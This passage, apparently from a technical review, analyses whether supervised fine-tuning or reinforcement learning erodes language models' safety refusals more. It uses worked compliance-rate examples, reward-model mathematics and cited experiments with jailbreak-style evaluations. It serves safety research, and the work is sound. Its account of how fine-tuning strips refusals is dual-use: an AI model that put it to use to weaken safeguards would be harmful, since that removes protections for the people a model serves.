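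Researchers who use a public preference dataset usually train on pairs that some other model wrote. If that model complies 60% of the time, both responses comply in 36% of the pairs and exactly one complies in another 48%. If annotators prefer the compliant response in 80% of these mixed pairs, compliant responses make up $0.36 + 0.8 \times 0.48 = 74.4\%$ of the preferred ones, and SFT reproduces that rate. The RLHF results do not change, because the reward gap and the starting model are the same.

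The table gives compliance rates for these cases, and for labellers who prefer refusal in 80% of mixed pairs.

| Training | Labellers mostly prefer compliance | Labellers mostly prefer refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| SFT, pairs from the starting model | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| SFT, pairs from a model that complies 60% of the time | 74.4% | 45.6% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 64% | 0.7% |
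| RLHF, β = 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If labellers prefer compliance, SFT on the starting model's own pairs underestimates the change from RLHF at all three values of $\beta$. SFT on the other model's pairs overestimates it at the two higher values and underestimates it at the lowest. RLHF would need a $\beta$ of about 2.8 to give the same compliance rate as SFT in the first case, and about 0.42 in the second. There is no general reason to expect a study's dataset to correspond to the $\beta$ that a developer would use.

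The substitute does worse in the right-hand column, where SFT can move the model in the wrong direction. Labellers prefer refusal four times out of five, yet SFT on the other model's pairs raises compliance from 10% to 45.6%. This is because both responses comply in 36% of those pairs, so the preferred response complies whatever the labellers prefer. A researcher who ran only SFT would report serious safety degradation from data on which RLHF would have made the model safer. The opposite mistake is possible if labellers prefer compliance but the pairs come from a model that complies only 1% of the time. SFT would then lower compliance from 10% to 1.6%, while RLHF would raise it to at least 30.8% for any $\beta$ of 1 or less.

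Using the starting model's own responses solves much of this problem. SFT and RLHF then always change the rate in the same direction if there are only two kinds of response, but they may not if there are more.

The 10% of responses that comply can be split into clumsy answers (9% of all responses) and polished ones (1%). Labellers prefer refusals to clumsy answers, and polished answers to refusals, 80% of the time in each case. The Bradley–Terry rewards are then $-\ln 4$ for a clumsy answer, 0 for a refusal and $\ln 4$ for a polished answer. SFT on the starting model's own pairs lowers compliance to 5.7%, because most compliant answers are clumsy and usually lose to refusals. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ also lowers it, to 6.5%. But compliance rises to 15.5% with $\beta = 0.5$, and exceeds 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$, where nearly all the compliant answers are polished.

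The reversal happens because SFT weights a response by its average chance of winning, which cannot exceed one, while RLHF weights it by an exponential of its reward. At low $\beta$, a rare response with a very high reward can almost alone determine the result, even if the reward model scored it too high by mistake.

### Repeated rounds of SFT

The factor-of-two limit applies to one round of training. If the trained model writes fresh pairs, labellers compare them and SFT runs again, the limit is then relative to that model rather than the original. In the first version of the example, where labellers prefer compliance 80% of the time, the compliance rate rises from 10% to 15.4%, 23%, 34%, 47% and 62% over five rounds. It passes the RLHF result for $\beta = 1$ in the third round and nearly reaches the result for $\beta = 0.5$ in the fifth.

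Ferbach and colleagues make this connection exact for a labeller who chooses from a very large number of candidates. As $K$ grows, one round of SFT on the chosen responses approaches

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_t(y')\,e^{r(y')}}$$

which is the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$. After $t$ rounds, the result equals RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. More candidates therefore help only up to a point when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model: in the compliance example, a single round can approach 30.8% but cannot exceed it. For any $K$ of at least 2, the average reward keeps rising over repeated rounds and the model converges on the highest-reward responses, provided that it fits each round perfectly.

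Their experiments illustrate the loss of variety. They retrained an image generator for ten rounds, favouring samples that a classifier strongly recognised as aeroplanes, and aeroplanes displaced the other nine kinds of image. When they instead favoured images of any kind that the classifier was confident about, the mix still became steadily more uneven. Adding real images to each round kept the mix roughly even and still raised the average reward. Each plotted curve comes from a single run, although three independent repetitions varied little. The models generated images rather than text, so the experiments support the mathematics but don't measure how large the effect is in language models.

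The number of rounds therefore matters in safety studies. SuperHF is one of these repeated methods because it alternates between sampling and supervised training. During one pass of SFT on a fixed preference dataset, the model never generates new responses to be judged, so this method does not belong in the same group.

### What the rejected responses add

Two datasets that differ only in their rejected responses produce the same SFT model, but they can produce opposite reward models.

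The two datasets below each contain 1,000 pairs of responses to the harmful request. In both, 744 of the preferred responses comply and 256 refuse. The preferred responses could be word for word the same in both datasets.

| Kind of pair | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses comply | 360 | 687 |
| Mixed, compliance preferred | 384 | 57 |
| Mixed, refusal preferred | 96 | 227 |
| Both responses refuse | 160 | 29 |

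Dataset A comes from the earlier case, in which the model complies 60% of the time and labellers prefer compliance. The pairs in dataset B were written by a model that complies about 83% of the time, and labellers chose refusal in about 80% of the mixed pairs, those with one compliant response and one refusal. SFT on either dataset gives 74.4% compliance. RLHF gives different results because a reward model learns about compliance only from the mixed pairs, in which labellers mostly chose compliance in dataset A and refusal in dataset B. Starting from the model that complies 10% of the time, RLHF with $\beta = 1$ gives 30.8% compliance on dataset A and 2.7% on dataset B.

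Changing the SFT run cannot recover this difference, because the preferred responses do not contain it. Longer training or a different learning rate changes how closely the model fits the 74.4%, but cannot show whether labellers chose compliance over refusal or had no refusal to choose. A researcher who still has the rejected responses can check this by counting the pairs with one compliant response and one refusal, and how often labellers preferred each.

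Dropping the rejected responses makes training more stable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a loss that simply pushes down the probability of rejected responses can keep improving forever while damaging the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes catastrophic failures of this kind and notes that an objective with only positive examples is bounded above. PPO also has some protection, because once the model stops producing a bad response, that response no longer appears in its training samples.

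### The argument that SFT is a form of reinforcement learning

Several papers argue that SFT and reinforcement learning are more alike than their formulas suggest. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025), the argument starts from data that someone has filtered to keep only the good responses. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a good response and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning would maximise the average of $R$ over the model's own responses. The available responses come from $\mu$, so the average needs a correction for the difference between the two distributions:

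$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y) + \text{constant}$$

The sum on the right is the SFT objective on the filtered data, multiplied by the share of responses that passed the filter. SFT therefore maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective. The proof assumes that $\mu$ could have produced every response that the trained model can produce.

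Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the two sides of the underlying inequality are equal only when the ratio is 1. If the starting model wrote the data, the ratio is 1 when training begins, so any increase in the bound guarantees at least as large an increase in the true objective. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the data. If another model wrote the data, the two sides differ from the start, and an increase in the bound does not guarantee any improvement in the true objective.

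Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, while the left gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A model that chooses at random gets an average reward of 0.75. Keeping only its successes leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones, so SFT on them produces a model that pulls right two thirds of the time and averages 0.83. Always pulling right would give 1, but SFT doesn't reach this because, as they put it, the procedure "cannot incorporate knowledge from failures".

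Calculating the bound for this example shows how quickly it loosens:

| Share of right pulls | True average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67% (SFT optimum) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

The bound is highest at the SFT optimum, and beyond that point it falls while the true reward continues to rise. It correctly predicts that SFT will improve on the starting model, but is little help in estimating how far beyond SFT reinforcement learning would go.

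Qin and Springenberg also proposed a weighted version of SFT that tightens the bound during training. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a Qwen model scored 66.7% after weighted SFT and 56.7% after ordinary SFT on the same thousand or so examples. The competition has 30 problems, so the two versions differ by three problems. This result fits the theory but is weak evidence about how much ordinary SFT loses.

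To apply the argument to preference data, the obvious choice is to set $R$ to 1 if the response won its pair and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many pairs, $R$ equals $w(y)$, so the matching reinforcement-learning objective is the model's win rate against the source of the pairs. RLHF instead maximizes a reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Even when SFT and RLHF both raise the win rate, they can stop at very different points. In the first version of the compliance example, SFT on the starting model's own pairs raises its win rate from 50% to 51.6%, while RLHF with $\beta = 1$ would raise it to 56.2%. A model that always complied would reach 77%.

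A second argument compares the updates rather than the objectives. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient, which is the average over the model's own samples of the reward times the direction that makes the sample more likely:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT update in the same form, where $\mathbf{1}[y=y_w]$ is 1 if the sample exactly matches the preferred response and 0 otherwise:

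$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y_w]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

SFT can be read as reinforcement learning in which a response gets a reward only if it matches the dataset's response word for word. The reward for a match is one divided by the model's current probability of writing that response. That makes it 1,000 if the model would write the response once in a thousand attempts, and 2 if it would write it half the time.

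The large reward exactly cancels the rarity of the sample, so SFT gives every preferred response the same weight, however unlikely the model is to produce it. Under the policy gradient, with an ordinary reward of 1, a response with a probability of one in a thousand has only a thousandth of that weight. This helps explain why the author of the pairs matters so much in SFT. If the dataset contains an answer that a safe model would almost never give, SFT trains on it at full weight, whereas PPO can train on such an answer only if the model happens to produce it.

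Wu and colleagues regard the inverse weighting as a defect and remove it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. With this change, a small Qwen model gained an average of 15.7 points across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2.1 points with ordinary SFT. This suggests the weighting matters in practice. However, they present the reinforcement-learning form only as a "theoretical lens", since SFT never samples from the model.

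Removing the weighting can cause other problems. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on 10,000 medical questions, ordinary SFT raised average accuracy by 2.0 points. Wu and colleagues' method left it 2.2 points below the starting model, and the trained model had drifted far from its starting point. A version of the method with a KL penalty gained 10.7 points. These experiments didn't measure safety, but they show that changing how strongly SFT weights unlikely text can greatly change the result.

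*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), goes further and treats SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The rewritten gradient is mathematically correct, but that doesn't make the methods interchangeable, because they maximise different rewards. The implied reward in SFT depends on which response the dataset contains and the probability the model currently assigns to it, and it changes throughout training. RLHF uses a fixed reward that also scores responses that appear in no dataset. In the compliance example, the two methods can still end at 74.4% and 30.8%, even though both can be written as policy gradients.

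### When the assumptions fail

Perfect fit is the least realistic assumption for SFT. The 15.4% result requires the model to learn the distribution of preferred responses, but a real dataset usually contains one preferred response per prompt. A model minimises its loss on such a dataset by memorising every response. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a starting probability of one half, memorisation would mean a divergence of $100\ln 2 \approx 69$ nats on its prompt, far above the ceiling of 0.69. One pass at a low learning rate stays much closer to the idealised result than many passes do. The factor-of-two limit therefore applies to a model that has learned the general pattern in its own preferred responses, but not necessarily to every SFT run on them.

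The derivations treat each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training can also change its answers to prompts outside the training data. The derivations place no limit on those changes. In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, Llama's share of maximally harmful answers rose more than fiftyfold on requests unrelated to the training data. Llama hadn't written the answers it was trained on, so the result doesn't contradict the limit of two, but it shows why a small change on the training prompts may come with a large change in refusals. RLHF has the same gap because its KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much each method weakens refusals in practice.

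RLHF depends more heavily on an accurate reward model. An error of $\delta$ in the gap between two rewards changes the odds by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 changes them about 150-fold. For the same reason, the claim that the RLHF results do not depend on who wrote the pairs is fragile. It holds if the reward model learns the correct gap, but a reward model trained only on another model's responses has to score the starting model's responses, which may look quite different. If few pairs include both a refusal and a compliant response, it also has few examples from which to learn the gap.

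RLHF can turn disagreement among labellers into near-certainty even when its Bradley–Terry model is accurate. A preference of 80 to 20 could mean that every labeller finds the choice slightly difficult, or that four fifths of them always prefer compliance and the rest always prefer refusal. The reward gap is the same in both cases. SFT on preferred responses keeps more of the disagreement because it moves the model less. With $\beta = 0.1$, a split of only 60 to 40 in favour of compliance would raise the compliance rate from 10% to 86.5% under RLHF, while SFT on the starting model's own pairs would raise it to 11.8%.

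The assumption of full optimisation matters most for rare behaviour. If a well-trained chat model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reward gap complies 99% of the time. But PPO can reinforce only responses that the model samples. Even if all 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's PPO stage had been harmful requests of this kind, one pass with one response per prompt would have produced about three compliant answers, so the model might well have refused almost as often after the run as before. SFT on another model's compliant answers would not have this problem, because the dataset supplies them.

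## Does SFT erase more safety behaviour than reinforcement learning?

Formulas for a single prompt can't show how training changes a model's answers to other prompts, which is where refusals learned earlier would disappear. The defence of SFT as a worst case assumes that SFT damages existing behaviour at least as much as RLHF does. Since 2025, several groups have compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. They mostly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and many of their tests measured knowledge or reasoning rather than refusals, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

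### Why imitation can overwrite unrelated behaviour

Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly in its usual brief style 50% of the time, correctly in a long formal style 10% of the time, and wrongly 40% of the time. If an SFT dataset comes from a model that always writes formally, a model that fits it perfectly will also always write formally. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one favours neither style. In the idealised case, the two styles keep their ratio of five to one, so the model ends up with 83% brief answers and 17% formal ones.

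Both trained models are always correct, but the SFT model diverges from the starting model by $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ nats, compared with $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ nats for the reinforcement learning model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved a general version of this. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a successful response and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_0$ be the starting model. Of all the models that always succeed, training with the policy gradient converges to

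$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi:\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=1} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This happens even without a KL penalty in the objective. Training can reinforce only the responses the model samples, so correct answers it already gives often receive most of the added probability. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical shape, which sets of neural networks generally lack, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

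SFT trains the model to copy the other model's vocabulary, length and tone along with its mathematics. The same parameters produce the model's style on maths questions and its refusals, so the more they have to change to reproduce these incidental features, the more likely the change is to disturb something else. A model could still, in principle, change its style on maths questions and keep all its refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet explained in detail how a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

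The theorem also relies on different responses receiving the same score. A maths checker scores every correct answer equally, so reinforcement learning can converge to the solution nearest the starting model. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, and with a small $\beta$ the RLHF optimum can lie far from the starting model. Sampling from the current model still slows the movement under RLHF, but the argument that training ends near the starting model is weaker.

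### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that has barely learned a new task will usually have forgotten little, so a fair comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning has to hold new learning constant. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods, with the same prompts, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and to train a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. For SFT, they collected correct worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

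They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best old-task performance each method achieved at a given level of new skill. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell substantially, most sharply for maths, where even small gains came with large losses. The same trade-off appeared on chemistry in larger SFT models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

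For the language models, the old tasks covered common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Only TruthfulQA came close to measuring safety, and none of the tasks tested refusals.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with Llama and Qwen chat models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT data were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative number is an improvement.

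| Model | Trained on | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction following | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction following | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six comparisons, GRPO also produced the larger gain on the new task, so SFT's losses in those three can't be the result of learning more. On Countdown, for example, Llama gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 25.5 with SFT.

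### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

If forgetting depended only on how far a model had diverged from its starting point, researchers could measure that divergence after SFT and after RLHF and predict which had done more damage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small image task, because training hundreds of language models to convergence would have taken too much compute. A network learned to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "8" was a correct label for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost.

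Including checkpoints from partway through training, they had about 500 runs for each method. On the digit task, they plotted forgetting against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which reverses the order of the two models in the usual RLHF penalty. Runs with SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve, and a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96. The KL direction used in RLHF gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of how far the parameters had moved gave at most 0.58. In the language models, the fit with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ had a lower $R^2$ of 0.71.

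Chen and colleagues found a much looser relationship. Across 18 models trained from small Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between the same divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only 27% of the variation. Their divergences range from 0.4 to 1,254.7, but a few extreme values don't explain the looser relationship, because the rank correlation of their published figures is about 0.54.

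The published figures support part of the original claim. In all six combinations of model and task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. The divergence was much less useful for comparing SFT on the larger Llama model's responses with SFT on the starting model's own responses. The version with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six combinations.

Comparisons across tasks were also unreliable. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 0.9 points on other tasks after GRPO on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9, but lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, with a divergence of only 3.0. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct exception, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning changed its outputs more than the SFT model did but kept more of its earlier ability. The paper suggests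 that SFT had reorganised the model's internal circuits more, which a comparison of outputs can miss.

A smaller divergence is therefore some evidence that one method will cause less forgetting than another on the same task, but researchers can't use a divergence of, say, 3 nats to predict how many refusals a model will lose.

### The loss and the source of the data

GRPO differs from ordinary SFT mainly in that the model writes its own training responses and the loss makes poor responses less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues added two methods to their chemistry experiment. The first repeatedly sampled from the current model and ran SFT on only its correct answers. The second was SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model, and they ran it on fixed correct and incorrect responses from other models.

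SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT, even though its loss used the incorrect responses. In this experiment, using fresh samples reduced forgetting, but learning from rejected responses did not.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Without the KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed much the same, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison between responses, which usually learned less but still forgot much less than SFT. These results weaken the usual reason for treating SFT as a worst case, which is that the KL penalty holds RLHF near its starting point, because most of that restraint seems to come from sampling the model's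 own responses.

Changing only the training data can reduce forgetting in SFT to the level seen with reinforcement learning. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. SFT on these labels preserved more of the old ability than reinforcement learning did. They also ran SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched that model's balance of accuracy and forgetting. In the same kind of test, Chen and colleagues ran SFT on responses generated during a GRPO run, and found slightly more forgetting and slightly less learning than with GRPO itself. Using SFT on such responses as a substitute saves no compute, since someone has to run the reinforcement learning first to obtain the data.

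Sampling from the starting model only once takes less compute, but did not work nearly as well. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

This doesn't contradict the formal bound on how far SFT can move a model trained on its own preferred responses, because the bound doesn't hold when the model memorises those responses. Chen and colleagues made two passes over the data, with a fairly high learning rate for the small models. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more passes.

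Collecting fresh responses at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. This version of SFT was at least as accurate on the new task as ordinary SFT, and it caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Training doesn't seem to require new samples at every step, as in PPO, but a single set from the starting model isn't enough.

When the responses come from another model, the damage depends on how well the two models match. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model on responses from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot far more broadly. The Qwen model even outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, which were outside its training task.

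The match between the training examples and the model also matters when SFT is meant to add safety. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two models on safety examples from DeepSeek-R1. The average safety score rose by 0.39 for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite model. Granite started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but its final score was still lower than the other model's. Jia and colleagues also found that Granite assigned lower probabilities to the text of the examples than the other model did.

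Training on preferred responses written by an unrelated model is therefore a particularly harsh form of SFT. Using pairs from the starting model would correct much of the error in the *direction* of a change, as the compliance example showed, but a study that trains on them for several passes could still overstate how much unrelated behaviour RLHF would erase. Generating new pairs between passes would help, but labellers or a reward model would have to judge the new responses, which would remove much of the saving from SFT.

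### Harmful requests after SFT and after RLVR

Average forgetting is a poor proxy for lost refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their old tasks but averaged their scores with those from the other tasks. Some of their SFT models were also so damaged that safety scores would be hard to interpret. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 0% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on a conversation benchmark, down from 41.6%. Such a model may be unable to give a useful answer to a harmful request, whether or not it still tends to refuse.

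*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* measured harmfulness directly, comparing six Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT against the models they started from. Seven of the models were trained on maths and one on coding. The test prompts were 1,418 unsafe instructions from five datasets, covering hate speech, physical danger, polarising topics and other harms. One classifier scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another labelled it harmful or not.

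After SFT, the average score rose by 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.87), and the share of harmful responses rose by 24.8 percentage points. After RLVR, the average score changed by −0.02 (interval −0.04 to 0.01), and the harmful share fell by 3.2 points. The statistical tests could detect only an increase in harmfulness, and they detected none for RLVR.

However, the RLVR average combines very different starting points. The table weights the paper's results for each dataset by the number of prompts in that dataset, to give the share of all 1,418 responses that the second classifier labelled harmful.

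| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
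| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The share of harmful responses rose slightly in all four RLVR models that started from a general-purpose model. It fell in the two that started from a maths-specialised model, which already gave harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts and had little safety behaviour to lose. The average change across the six models is negative because these two falls were large.

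The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model gives the most useful comparison, because it was the starting point for both SFT models and one RLVR model. RLVR raised its harmful share by 4 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 15 points in one model and 34 in the other. Nearly all of the RLVR increase came from the largest dataset, where the share rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. SFT did more damage, but "RLVR maintains safety" is too strong a summary for the kind of model most safety studies start from.

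The SFT and reinforcement learning models were not closely matched either. The SFT models, s1.1 and OpenThinker, came from other groups with their own data and training settings. The study didn't match the models on amount of training or gain in maths ability, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues matched theirs on new skills. It therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from SFT itself rather than from those particular datasets.

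RLVR also differs from RLHF in what it rewards. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* derives a formula that explains why this matters. Let $s(y)$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be the weight that the optimum gives to a response with reward $r(y)$. In simplified form, training changes the share of safe responses to a prompt by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

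If reward and safety are independent, their covariance is zero and the share doesn't change. Independence is plausible when the reward is for getting a sum right, but much less plausible when the reward comes from people's preferences, because a compliant answer to a harmful request can also look more helpful. According to the paper, safety and capability are harder to separate under RLHF and DPO.

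Even for RLVR, the formula covers only the reward on a given prompt. A maths checker gives no reward for any answer to a harmful request, so the formula predicts no change on such requests. It leaves out changes that spread through shared parameters, and those changes could explain the small increases in the table.

### Six training objectives on the same tasks

Researchers can separate the effect of the loss more cleanly by training on the same tasks with different objectives. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four Gemma and Qwen models. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), engineering questions (from SuperGPQA), legal reasoning and cybersecurity. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested four objectives:

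- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt, so that the model learns to behave differently after each marker.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will link such behaviour to the request.
- **ORPO** adds a contrast between preferred and rejected responses to the SFT loss.
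- **KL-regularised fine-tuning** adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

They trained on between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens, then sent harmful requests in five kinds of disguise, such as role play or a request for a Wikipedia article. At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the training objective made little difference to the attack success rate. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens on GSM8K, the rates diverged, rising most steeply for SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, the rate was 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. But maths accuracy was 60.0% for ORPO and 73.5% for inoculation prompting, so some of ORPO's robustness may reflect weaker learning.

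Attack success rate rose by similar amounts under SFT and DPO, which fits the chemistry experiment, where SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This is the best evidence here that SFT can stand in for an offline preference method when the training task is harmless. But the DPO pairs deliberately used unsafe responses as the rejected examples. DPO's attack success rate rose even though these pairs gave it direct information about what to avoid, which SFT lacked. On ordinary preference pairs, where the rejected response may be a refusal, DPO could degrade safety more than SFT. The DPO loss printed in the paper also omits the usual reference model.

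The averages are less clear than the curves. These are the mean attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over all training budgets and attacks, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
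| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

The table doesn't support Vennemeyer and colleagues' summary that SFT and DPO "consistently exhibit higher vulnerability across domains", especially on maths and engineering. On GSM8K, SFT has the second-lowest mean and KL-regularised training has the highest, and these two intervals don't overlap. On each of the other three datasets, all six intervals overlap and the means differ by at most 1.6 points.

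The curves could still be right, because an average over budgets doesn't show whether a rate starts low and rises only at the larger budgets. If so, the evidence against SFT comes from the largest budgets, and mainly from GSM8K.

The KL-regularised result is hard to interpret. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the printed formula subtracts the divergence from a loss that training minimises, which would reward divergence. The subtraction is probably a misprint, since the same models stayed very stable on another test, which measured agreement with narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic statements. Agreement increased after SFT and DPO at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, but hardly at all with ORPO or the KL penalty. Truthfulness and toxicity scores mostly stayed steady under every objective. Ranking the objectives by a single measure of "safety" would hide these differences.

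The study trained models on fixed responses with all six objectives, so its results can't show how on-policy reinforcement learning would compare. The experiments also used LoRA, which updates only small added sets of parameters, and the authors caution that full fine-tuning could behave differently.

### How far SFT is a worst case

For harmless tasks with verifiable rewards, SFT on another model's responses probably erases more than reinforcement learning does. The evidence is strong for general abilities but weaker for refusals, where the 32-billion-parameter comparison also found more erosion after SFT, but the SFT and reinforcement learning were poorly matched. Even for these tasks, SFT only tends to be the "worst case". The Qwen model that did better on GPQA-Diamond after SFT is an exception, and an SFT run with a low learning rate may do little damage because the model has learned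 little.

Reinforcement learning can also erase old behaviour, particularly when the new behaviour is very different. Chen and colleagues simulated this with simple bell-shaped distributions in place of a language model. When the simulated model had one peak for its old behaviour and another for the new, reinforcement learning kept the old peak almost intact, but began to lose it as the target moved further away. When the model had only a single peak, reinforcement learning erased slightly more of the old behaviour than SFT did. Language models surely have many peaks, but RLHF could still erase old behaviour if the preference dataset rewards behaviour very unlike the starting model's.

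How much safety behaviour fine-tuning erases also depends on the original safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that refusals are fragile under later fine-tuning when a model has learned them from fixed target texts. The worst case for one safety-trained model may therefore not be the worst for another.

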